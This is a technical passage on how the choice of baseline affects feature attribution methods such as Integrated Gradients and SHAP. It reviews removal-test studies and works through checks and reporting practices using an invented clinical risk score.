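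Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about attribution methods in *Back to the Baseline*. They proved that when zero replaces removed features in a linear model, IG with a zero baseline achieves the best possible deletion score. They also claim that if the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, the best ranking is by gradient alone. That ranking appears to be backwards. The noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, which increases the output most for features with large positive weights, so removing the features with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. The best ranking still depends on how removed features are replaced, which is their main point.

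In a deep network, replacing one feature can change the effect of the others, so a baseline that matches the replacement value isn't certain to score best on a removal test. We need experiments to measure how much the choice matters in these networks.

### Comparing baselines on 1,000 images

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee used IG or expected gradients with several kinds of baseline to rank the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They then replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the mean or with blurred pixels, and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. They used a random ranking as a control.

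Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did about as well as these when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, as expected from the linear example. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether uniform noise would likewise do better if noise replaced the removed pixels, but left that experiment for later work. The good result for the training data is harder to explain by a match between the baseline and the replacement pixels, since the test never used other photographs as replacements.

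When pixels are replaced one by one, the network can also still tell roughly what was there, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which they replaced a whole box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. In this test, all the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise.

The near-tie probably arises because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. A map of random positive values also has its centre of mass there, typically within a pixel of the middle for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the box covers the subject even if the map contains no information about the network. The result is weak evidence about the baselines, but it shows that a control can score so well that a test cannot tell good maps from useless ones.

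The comparison also depended on settings that the researchers called somewhat arbitrary. They used one blur width and one noise level, and gave every method 500 samples, which may have disadvantaged methods that average over many baselines. They presented the comparison as evidence that evaluation is hard and did not name a best baseline.

### No best baseline for tabular data

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar comparison on five tabular datasets:

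| Dataset | Records | Features | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Activity Recognition | 10,299 | 561 | Which of six activities a person is doing |
| Fraud Detection | 50,000 | 30 | Whether a card transaction is fraudulent |
| Communities | 1,993 | 100 | Whether a US community has a high crime rate |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | Whether an email is spam |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | 11 | Whether a defendant will reoffend |

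The researchers tested six kinds of baseline: constant, most distant, blurred, Gaussian noise, uniform noise and an average over training records. They used each one with IG, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on a neural network with one hidden layer, and with KernelSHAP on a support vector machine. For each combination, they replaced a growing share of the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured the drop in the classifier's F1 score, counting a steep drop as a good result.

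No baseline was best throughout. The uniform and most distant baselines often barely beat the random control, if at all, while the other four were competitive. On the fraud data, all six did equally well. Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions improve when the baselines follow the distribution of the data, because independent uniform draws and extreme values can produce records unlike any real one.

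That explanation is plausible, but the test's replacement values could also explain the result. The researchers had standardised the continuous features, so each averaged zero. If the noise was also centred on zero, the typical replacement was close to an average record, as were a constant baseline of zero and the average over training records. The most distant baseline, by contrast, was as far from the input as possible. Repeating the test with extreme replacement values would help distinguish the two explanations.

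Uniform noise was among the best baselines on photographs and among the worst on the tabular datasets. The studies differ in their data, models and replacement values, so either result may be a poor guide for another application.

### Rankings that change with the replacement value

Picard and colleagues varied the replacement value while scoring more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, an image network, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their 11 kinds of replacement included zero, the dataset mean, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on the replacement. Deletion was just as unstable in a further test on a vision transformer, with nine kinds of replacement and 6,000 explanations.

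Insertion produced much steadier rankings on ResNet50, although somewhat less so on the transformer. But insertion begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, which the network was never trained on. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion favours whichever method makes the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps. Methods can do this consistently, which explains the steady rankings, without identifying the features that the network uses.

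Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't stop the rankings from depending on the replacement. Picard and colleagues tested this difference with ten kinds of replacement and 12 attribution methods, and the rankings still changed. An earlier study had proposed the difference as a more consistent measure. Picard and colleagues think that study found more stability because it hadn't tried replacements that remove a lot of information. DiffID, the score that Kim and colleagues used for Spectral Integrated Gradients, has the same form.

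A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) normally replace pixels with zero for deletion and with a blurred copy for insertion, which they describe as standard practice. To check how much this difference matters, they scored three methods on one network using the same kind of replacement for both tests. RISE hides random parts of an image, and Ra-NEM trains a second network to produce rankings that score well on these tests. Each score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

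| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| IG | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The scores shifted, but the order of the methods stayed the same. But Ra-NEM had trained on all three kinds of replacement, so its lead is unsurprising. Three methods with large gaps between them are also easier to rank than 15. Scores for different baselines of a single method can be much closer together. In Yang and colleagues' test on ResNet-34, the same difference between insertion and deletion scores was 0.290 for local path integration and 0.267 for expected gradients. That 0.023 gap is smaller than the 0.069 shift in RISE's score between zero and blur replacement.

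### A replacement designed for the network

Picard and colleagues propose choosing the replacement by two criteria. It should remove information, which they measure by how much the network's class scores fall. It should also keep the image close to the training data, which they measure by the distance to the most similar training example in the network's internal representation. None of the usual replacements did well on both. ResNet50 confidently predicted a class for most images made only of replacement values, so even an image that looks empty to a person can contain evidence for the network.

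A generative model can fill a gap with realistic content, but that content may put back what the test was meant to remove. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an attribution map correctly highlights that snow. The test removes the snow, but the generative model fills the gap with new snow to match the rest of the winter scene. The network's score hardly changes, so the correct map looks wrong.

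Their remedy is an image that leaves the network's penultimate layer inactive. They describe the image by its spatial frequencies, fix the strength of each frequency at its average over the dataset, and search for the phases (the positions of the waves) that bring the layer's activations as close to zero as possible. With h for those activations, M for the fixed strengths, φ for the phases and F⁻¹ for the operation that turns frequencies back into an image,

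$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\bigl\lVert h\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(M e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

The resulting image is the same for every input but differs greatly between networks. It balanced the two criteria better than the usual replacements did. Part of this success comes from the search itself, because it pushes activations towards zero, and both the class scores and the measure of closeness depend on those activations. Picard and colleagues don't report whether the new image makes rankings more accurate. Testing that would require a network whose correct attributions are known.

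The same search could also supply a baseline for IG. In AttributionLab's colour task, the maximum-entropy search could return an image with equal numbers of coloured pixels, which the same search would reject because the image's counts aren't zero. But an image of unfamiliar colours could still produce counts of zero if its random effects cancelled out.

### Removal tests against known attributions

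Removal tests can be checked in AttributionLab because its weights are set by hand. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the correct attributions, then by each removal test, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relationship. All the tests used black as the replacement value.

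| Setting | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour task, labelled as having the unseen-data effect | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Colour task, labelled as free of it | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| White-pixel task, where black is the true baseline | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At first sight, this shows that unfamiliar replacement values make the tests unreliable. Zhang and colleagues conclude this in their main text, because the output may change greatly when the replacement was absent from the network's training data, even if the removed pixel didn't matter.

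The gap between the two colour settings doesn't isolate the effect, however, because the two rows use different correct rankings and the network in the middle row still reacts to unfamiliar colours. The settings differed in the weights of the counting layers, which were uneven in one and equal in the other. According to the paper's appendix, the correlations did not improve significantly.

The published correlations are also uncertain. Recalculating them from the published ranks gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the top row and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 for the middle row. Each colour ranking covers only eight methods, so a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only one of the six published values for the colour task exceeds that threshold.

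The near-perfect agreement in the white-pixel task is also partly an artifact of how the tests were adapted. The network outputs a remainder, which can stay the same even after many relevant pixels have been removed. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced one pixel at a time and counted the steps at which the output changed. That count equals the number of white pixels replaced, so the adapted tests come close to checking the correct answer directly.

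The ranks of individual methods reveal more than the correlations. In the top row's setting, both insertion and deletion ranked IG first of the eight methods, but it ranked seventh by the correct attributions. IG had apparently used a black baseline, the same colour as the replacement. A deletion test that turns background pixels black disturbs the network in the same way as that baseline, and this disturbance improves IG's score. The two tests can also give contradictory results for the same maps, as with DeepSHAP, which ranked second by deletion and last by insertion.

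Sensitivity-N did detect one real fault: DeepSHAP's attributions correlated negatively with the output changes, which fits the sign errors found by comparison with the correct attributions. But when the replacement values are unfamiliar to the model, a poor correlation alone can't show whether the attributions or the test is at fault.

### Retraining the model after removal

One solution to the problem of unfamiliar replacement values is to train a new model on them, as Kim and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes an earlier test of this kind by Hooker and colleagues, which removes the highest-ranked features from both the training and test data and measures how much accuracy the new model loses. A large loss should mean that the removed features were informative. The test requires retraining the model for every attribution method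 and every share of features removed.

Correlated features cause a more basic problem. Suppose a model uses only one of two features that contain the same information. A correct attribution map ranks that feature first. But when the feature is removed, a model retrained without it learns to use the other and performs just as well, so the test makes the correct map look worthless.

A removal test can score a wrong attribution map above a correct one. In a hypothetical example, features A and B are identical, and a model can reach 95% accuracy with either one but only 70% with feature C alone. The model being explained relies mainly on A, slightly on C, and not at all on B.

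| Attribution map | Ranking | Removed features | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A, C, B | A and C | 95% |
| Wrong | A, B, C | A and B | 70% |

The wrong map causes the larger loss and so wins the test, although it credits a feature that the model ignores. Retraining shows which features contain information that any model could use. That helps with choosing what data to collect, but a user choosing a baseline wants to know what this model does.

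### When to reject a baseline

Removal tests can still detect a baseline whose attributions are no better than a random ranking, but the result also depends on the replacement values. In the linear example, IG from (0, 5) scored worse than a random order when the replacements were (0, 0), even though its attributions were correct. A single failure is therefore not enough to reject a baseline.

The test needs several different kinds of replacement values, including the candidate baseline. If the candidate is a background set, the replacements can come from randomly drawn members of the set. A candidate is most likely to score well when the replacement values match it. If its attributions fail to beat several random rankings in that case and with the other replacements too, the user has good reason to drop it for that model and method. The failure may come from the method, such as from DeepSHAP's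 approximation errors, so the user should try the same baseline with another method before concluding that the baseline is at fault.

A removal test can't be used to judge rankings if the network still confidently predicts the original class when every feature has its replacement value, because the score then has little room to fall under any ranking. Running the network once on the fully replaced input will show whether this is the case. The comparison with random rankings also needs enough inputs to show that the difference isn't due to chance.

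By this standard, the results of Haug and colleagues are a reason to suspect, but not yet reject, uniform and most distant baselines on tabular data, because the study replaced features only with random noise. On photographs, uniform noise clearly beat the random control, so a rejection applies only to one model and one kind of data.

Beating a random ranking is weak evidence for a baseline. In AttributionLab, maps made with a black baseline apparently came first on two tests even though they credited irrelevant pixels. If several baselines beat a random ranking, their scores are a poor basis for choosing between them, because a different replacement value could reverse the order.

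## Checking a baseline and reporting what depends on it

Removal tests rarely show which of several baselines to use, but other checks can detect a bad one. The checks that take the least compute need only one run of the model, so it makes sense to do them before those that require training a new network. Each check misses some errors, so even a baseline that passes them all may be wrong.

An invented risk score shows what each check can find. The model uses a patient's blood glucose, in milligrams per decilitre, and age in years:

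$$\text{risk}=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(70-\text{glucose})}{10}+\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{glucose}-180)}{20}+\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{age}-60)}{10}$$

Risk rises when glucose falls below 70 or climbs above 180, and with every year of age past 60. An 80-year-old patient with a glucose of 50 gets 2 points for glucose and 2 for age, for a total risk of 4. IG, DeepSHAP and exact Baseline Shapley all give the attributions below, because each ReLU depends on only one feature.

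| Baseline | Output at baseline | Glucose | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (glucose 0, age 0) | 7 | −5 | +2 | −3 |
| Healthy reference (glucose 100, age 40) | 0 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| High-glucose patient (glucose 250, age 70) | 4.5 | −1.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Set of the healthy reference and the high-glucose patient | 2.25 | +0.25 | +1.5 | +1.75 |

### Reading the baseline's values and output

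The first check is to print the baseline as the model receives it, after preprocessing, and convert it back to ordinary units. Suppose the software standardises glucose with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 40, and age with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15. A record of zeros in the original units reaches the model as (−2.75, −3.67). If the user instead passes zeros directly to the model, the baseline is a 55-year-old with a glucose of 110. Users might describe either as a "zero baseline" in a report, but glucose gets an attribution of −5 with the first and +2 with the second.

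Ordinary units also help people who know the data to spot values with an unintended meaning. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of blood sugar. A model that has learned that very low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia) is dangerous won't treat a value of 0 as a missing measurement. The article also describes a hypothetical patient whose blood sugar really is 0, which would be fatal. As with the heart rate of zero in *XAI-Units*, an all-zero baseline would give this value no attribution, even though it would add 7 points to the risk score above.

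Inspecting a baseline doesn't show how the model treats values that look reasonable. A doctor would consider a 40-year-old with a glucose of 100 a sensible reference, but if the model was trained only on patients over 65, its training data contains no one like that. The user should therefore also search the training data for records close to the baseline.

The next step is to run the model on the baseline. The zero baseline has a risk of 7 and the patient has a risk of 4, so the attributions explain why the patient's risk is 3 points lower than that of a newborn with no sugar in the blood. This baseline is therefore unsuitable for explaining why the patient is at risk. For a background set, it helps to record each member's output as well as the average. The set in the table has an average of 2.25, but one member has no risk and another has a higher risk than the patient.

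With a classifier, the user should read the baseline's scores for all classes. The near-zero check recommended by Sundararajan and colleagues covers only the class being explained, and a baseline can easily pass it when the network has 1,000 classes. If the network gives a black image a 90% probability of being a computer screen, the other 999 classes average 0.01% each. The score for "killer whale" is then probably close to zero, but the baseline contains strong evidence for another class. Even neutral scores for every class don't guarantee a good baseline, because errors at thousands of pixels can cancel out, as they can with a black baseline on a dark grey background.

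### Moving the baseline slightly

The failure that Zhang and colleagues found suggests a test that works on any model. An analyst can change the baseline by an amount that shouldn't alter its meaning, such as raising every intensity from 0 to 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, while keeping everything else the same. The analyst can then compare the model's outputs at the two baselines and the attributions computed with each. If the model treats both black and very dark grey as absence, the outputs and attributions should be similar.

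Some change in the attributions is normal when the baseline shifts. In a linear model, adding 20 to a pixel's baseline value lowers its attribution by 20 times its weight, which is about 8% of the largest attribution the pixel could have with a black baseline. Much larger changes, or changes of sign across whole regions, suggest that the model treats the two baselines very differently. Trying shifts of several sizes makes this easier to see, because doubling a small shift roughly doubles the change in the attributions if the model is smooth, while a threshold in the model produces a sudden jump.

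The size of the shift matters too, as AttributionLab's colour task shows. According to the task's formulas, the network reacts the same way to (10, 10, 10) as to black, because both colours are unfamiliar. A shift from 0 to 10 would therefore leave the attributions almost unchanged, and a user might think they were reliable when both sets were wrong. A shift from 0 to 20 would expose the problem without showing which baseline is right, and a shift from 20 to 40 would look just as alarming. Here the training images would identify the right baseline, since they contain the dark grey but neither of the other colours.

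In the risk example, raising the zero baseline's glucose from 0 to 5 changes the model's output at that baseline from 7 to 6.5 and the glucose attribution from −5 to −4.5. The change is gradual, but it shows that low glucose raises the model's predicted risk. Raising the healthy reference's glucose from 100 to 105 changes nothing. Any baseline with a glucose between 70 and 180 and an age of 60 or less gives the same attributions, so the user doesn't have to defend choosing a glucose of exactly 100 and an age of exactly 40.

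### Plotting the output along the path

A plot of the model's output at points between the baseline and the input shows how the output changes along IG's path. The next table gives the risk at five points on each path.

| Share of the path covered | From zeros | From the healthy reference | From the high-glucose patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 0.00 | 4.50 |
| 25% | 5.75 | 0.00 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
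| 75% | 3.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The output falls and then rises along the third path because glucose drops from 250 (dangerously high) through the healthy range to 50 (dangerously low). The glucose attribution of −1.5 is the sum of a 3.5-point fall and a 2-point rise, which you couldn't tell from the attribution or the outputs at the two ends. A plot of each feature's running total would also show that glucose causes the turn.

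The shape of the curve can be hard to interpret. For the photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the score for the correct class rose steeply near the black baseline and then flattened. This may be ordinary saturation, in which a faint version of the object is enough for the network to recognise it. But large gradients near zero, like those *Jacobian Scopes* found in a language model, would also make the output change most at the start. If the output changes steeply there, the user should check whether the inputs on that stretch resemble anything in the training data.

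A plot may not show the effects of two features that push the output in opposite directions at the same time, because they cancel and the line stays flat. It may also not show a sudden change between two plotted points. In AttributionLab, a background pixel's effect on the output changes only in the last 1.7% of the path from black, so the plot needs extra points near both ends. For DeepSHAP, the plot still describes the model, but it doesn't show how the attributions were computed, because DeepSHAP runs the network only at the two ends of the path.

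### What a correct sum can show

Any baseline gives a correct sum if IG uses enough steps, so checking the sum can reveal only numerical error. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing the gap between the sum and the difference in outputs with the size of the output. That test can be too lenient when the input and the baseline have similar outputs. With 100 steps, the IG attributions for the high-glucose patient's baseline sum to −0.4 instead of −0.5. The gap is only 2.5% of the patient's risk of 4, but 20% of the difference that the attributions should explain.

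The zero baseline is the worst in the table but gets the best result. With 100 steps it has no gap, since its attributions of −5 and +2 add up to exactly −3. DeepSHAP doesn't approximate an integral, so a gap there points to a software fault or an unsupported layer.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), which describes an open-source explanation library, gives an example in which changing the baseline reverses the sign of every Shapley value. The model adds up four features, and the input is (1, 2, 3, 4), so the output is 10. With an all-zero baseline, the Shapley values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 background points drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Both sets add up correctly to the output minus the average baseline output, which is 0 in the first case and 20.36 in the second.

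The negative values are correct for a comparison with a typical case, because all four inputs are below the background average of about 5. The paper describes them as less intuitive and a poor reflection of how the model works, but it also acknowledges that choosing zeros required knowing the formula, which users of real models don't have.

### Attribution where nothing should matter

Some parts of an input should have no influence on the output, such as the padding around an image or an arbitrary code in a medical record. If such a part receives substantial attribution, either the model uses it or the baseline has caused an error. The user can tell which by replacing that part with other values from the data. If the output changes, the model uses that part, and the attribution has revealed a fault in the model. Otherwise, the baseline is the likely cause.

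Suppose the risk formula also contains the term 1.5 × ReLU(1 − ward), where the hospital numbers its wards from 1 to 3. The term is zero for every real ward, so moving the patient from ward 2 to ward 1 or 3 leaves the risk at 4. But if the baseline's ward is 0, the term adds 1.5 points to the baseline's output, so the ward gets an attribution of −1.5. Changing the baseline's ward to 1 makes this attribution zero.

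In an image, the user should add up the absolute attributions over the region, because positive and negative errors at different pixels can cancel. The region should also differ from the baseline. A black border always gets zero attribution from a black baseline, so zero attribution there is uninformative. The check also doesn't test how a method divides attribution among the features that matter. In the risk example, setting the ward to 1 corrects the ward's attribution but leaves glucose's at −5.

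### Planting a feature in a test model

The most demanding check is to build a case where part of the answer is known:

1. Add a marker that reveals the correct answer to a copy of the training data.
2. Train a new network of the same design on this copy.
3. Remove the marker from the test data and confirm that accuracy falls.
4. Restore the marker and compute attributions with each candidate baseline. The marker should rank near the top.

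Step 3 is necessary because a network can have perfect accuracy and still ignore a planted feature. Zhang and colleagues trained one such network on two images. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar procedure for text, in which researchers insert known shortcut words, confirm that the model uses them and check that they rank near the top.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* trained a network on handwritten digits with a grey patch in the top left corner, whose intensity was 255 × y/9 for the digit y. The network reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients with training images as baselines highlighted the patch. An edge detector that didn't use the network highlighted the digit, which looked like a better explanation to a person. Judging baselines by how sensible their maps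 look would therefore have favoured the wrong map.

The patch formula also causes a problem for low digits when the baseline is black. For the digit 0, the patch has an intensity of 0, the same as the baseline, so IG gives it no attribution even if the network relies on it. For the digit 1, the intensity is only 28, which is still close to black. A black baseline could pass this test on images of nines and fail it on images of zeros, so users should check the results for each class separately.

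Planting a feature tests a baseline only on that feature. If a marker adds 3 points to the risk score, every baseline without the marker gives it an attribution of +3, including the zero baseline, whose value for glucose is misleading. The test model is also a different network from the one in use, and the two may respond differently to the same baseline.

### Comparing the baselines that remain

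Several baselines may pass these checks, so the next step is to find out which conclusions depend on the choice. Only the baseline should change from run to run. Sarpong and Commey's proposed procedure for investigating disagreements between methods also suits this comparison. The user confirms that all runs explain the same output and the same kind of feature, then measures the approximation error against a run with more steps or samples.

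Three measures are useful together. The simplest is the share of features whose attributions have the same sign under both baselines. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the features agrees. One version, Kendall's tau, compares every pair of features. With C pairs in the same order in both rankings, D pairs in the opposite order, and n features without ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

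It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists of top features, A and B:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two top-five lists that share four features have a Jaccard index of 4/6, or 0.67. Šarčević and Frid compared IG baselines for brain recordings using Kendall's tau and the overlap of the top one, three and five electrodes. With 19 electrodes, two random top-five lists share about 1.3 electrodes on average, so a small overlap is not evidence of agreement.

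A ranking can use signed attributions or their absolute values, and the choice can determine whether two baselines agree. In the risk example, age and glucose have attributions of +2 and −5 under the zero baseline, and +1.5 and +0.25 under the background set. By signed value, age ranks first under both, so Kendall's tau is 1. By absolute value, glucose ranks first under the zero baseline but second under the background set, so tau is −1.

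Baselines can also agree on which features are most important but disagree on the size of their effects. *FlyHack* (2026) explains a vision network whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. It measures each connection's effect by intervening on it, then checks whether IG and a second gradient-based method predict these effects with different baselines. Both methods ranked the important connections highly with every baseline, but the size of an attribution was meaningful only for the intervention its baseline represented. Attributions could be inaccurate even with a matching baseline. When the intervention replaced a connection's activity with values from another input, IG's correlation with the measured effects was 0.638 for one of the network's behaviours and only 0.118 for the other.

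*FlyHack* also repeated every calculation three times. The repeats ranked the connections almost identically and always had the same top 20, so random variation can't explain the differences between baselines. A user who samples baselines at random needs a similar control.

The comparison has to be repeated for each model. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines on several image networks and found that their effects depended on the network. On one of its scores, where higher is better, uniform noise scored higher than a zero baseline on EVA-02 (0.618 against 0.591) but lower on ResNet101 (0.455 against 0.489). Scores can also conflict on a single network. On EVA-02, a baseline made by shuffling windows of the image was the best of the twelve on another score but the worst on deletion.

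It is also better to compare baselines on many inputs than on one, since two baselines can seem to disagree about an input only because one of them is close to it. Higgs and colleagues used the mean state as the baseline for their simplified weather system, and all three variables appeared unimportant when the system was near the centre of the attractor. States there are close to the baseline, so there is little difference to explain.

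### Features whose sign changes

In the risk example, only age has a positive attribution with all three of the original candidates: the zeros, the healthy reference and the set. The attributions for glucose are −5, +2 and +0.25. Each of them answers a different question:

- **Zeros:** Why is the patient's risk lower than that of a newborn with no blood sugar? Glucose of 50 is much less dangerous than glucose of 0.
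- **Healthy reference:** Why is the patient at greater risk than a healthy 40-year-old? Low glucose and old age each add 2 points.
- **Background set:** Why is the patient's risk above the average for these two people? Mostly because of age.

Nobody is likely to need an answer to the first question, so the user can discard the zero baseline. Glucose's attribution is positive under both remaining baselines, but the +0.25 is an average of +2 and −1.5, so it depends on the mix of people in the set. If nine in ten had the healthy reference's values and the rest had the high-glucose patient's, the attribution would be +1.65. If more than 57% had the high-glucose patient's values, it would be negative.

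A clinical study, *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022), tested how this mix affects SHAP values for a real model. The rarer outcome made up 8.8% of the original background data and 50% of the balanced version. Balancing changed the ranking of variables somewhat, but the most and least important ones, such as blood urea nitrogen and age, stayed in roughly the same places. It also removed most of the points that broke the general pattern between a variable's value and its SHAP value.

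The study treats the tidier pattern as an improvement, but it also acknowledges that unusual points can be genuine outliers, in which case removing them hides something a doctor might want to investigate. Using the balanced set also means comparing each patient with a population in which the rare outcome is more than five times as common as in the original data. That comparison may be useful, but it differs from a comparison with the original population, so a report should give the set's mix of outcomes as well as its size.

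When an attribution changes sign between baselines, the user should first check whether the attributions are large enough to matter. A change from +0.01 to −0.01 with a standard error of 0.04 is noise. A change from +2 to −1.5 needs an explanation. In this example, the sign changes because both low and high glucose are dangerous in the formula. For a real network, the user can plot the output while varying only that feature and keeping the others at the patient's values. A U-shaped curve would explain the change. If the curve rises or falls steadily, the sign may have changed because one baseline is above the patient's value and the other below it, or because another feature alters this feature's effect.

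Both results then belong in the report, each with its comparison. Averaging them into one number would suggest that the feature hardly matters, and omitting the feature would hide a real danger. It is unclear how often signs change in practice. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* does not contain the finding that Sarpong and Commey attribute to it, that zero and mean baselines disagree on the sign for most features.

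Readers can also misunderstand a sign that doesn't change. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* proposes that the sign should show how an increase or decrease in a feature affects the prediction. In its example, a model separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients by the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. If a larger volume points to health, it should have a positive attribution by this standard. IG doesn't guarantee this. The patient's glucose is below the healthy reference, so it gets +2 even though raising it would lower the risk. The report should therefore say "a glucose of 50 instead of 100 added 2 points", not "glucose increases risk".

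### A reporting list

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions like these. It covers the question (the model and output, the features, the baseline), the method (what absence means, the path or sampling, the properties it satisfies, the approximation error) and the evidence (a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, the known weaknesses). They present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The shorter list below covers only what depends on the baseline, filled in for the example patient.

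| What to report | Entry for the patient | Does the ten-item checklist ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison intended, in words | Why is this patient at greater risk than a healthy 40-year-old? | Only indirectly, through the baseline |
| Baseline values after preprocessing, with ordinary units | −0.25 and −1, meaning a glucose of 100 and an age of 40 | It asks for the baseline but doesn't mention preprocessing |
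| The model's output at the baseline | 0, compared with 4 for the patient | No |
| Size and source of any background set | None for the main result; two people, one healthy and one with high glucose, for the alternative | Yes, the distribution and the number of samples |
| Results under alternative baselines | Glucose +2 and age +2 in the main result; +0.25 and +1.5 with the set | No |

The two missing items matter because a study can satisfy the checklist with a poor baseline. One of the survey's own examples uses IG to explain an image classifier, with a blurred photograph as the baseline. It reports the width of the blur, the 200 steps and an integration error below 1%, but not the network's score for the blurred photograph, so a reader can't tell whether the network still recognised the object in it. It also reports a stability score, but this measures how much the attributions change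 when the input changes slightly while the baseline stays the same.

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is correct behaviour, and is a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one. That is reasonable for the healthy reference and the set, which researchers use to answer different questions about the patient. But a researcher could report a baseline of zeros and still lead a doctor to think that low glucose protected the patient. Reporting the model's output of 7 at that baseline would warn the doctor that something was wrong.

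Two sentences are enough for the patient's doctor: "Being 80 raised the risk score in both comparisons, and by 2 points in the comparison with a healthy 40-year-old. A glucose of 50 also added 2 points compared with a normal level, but a glucose of 250 would have given a higher score."
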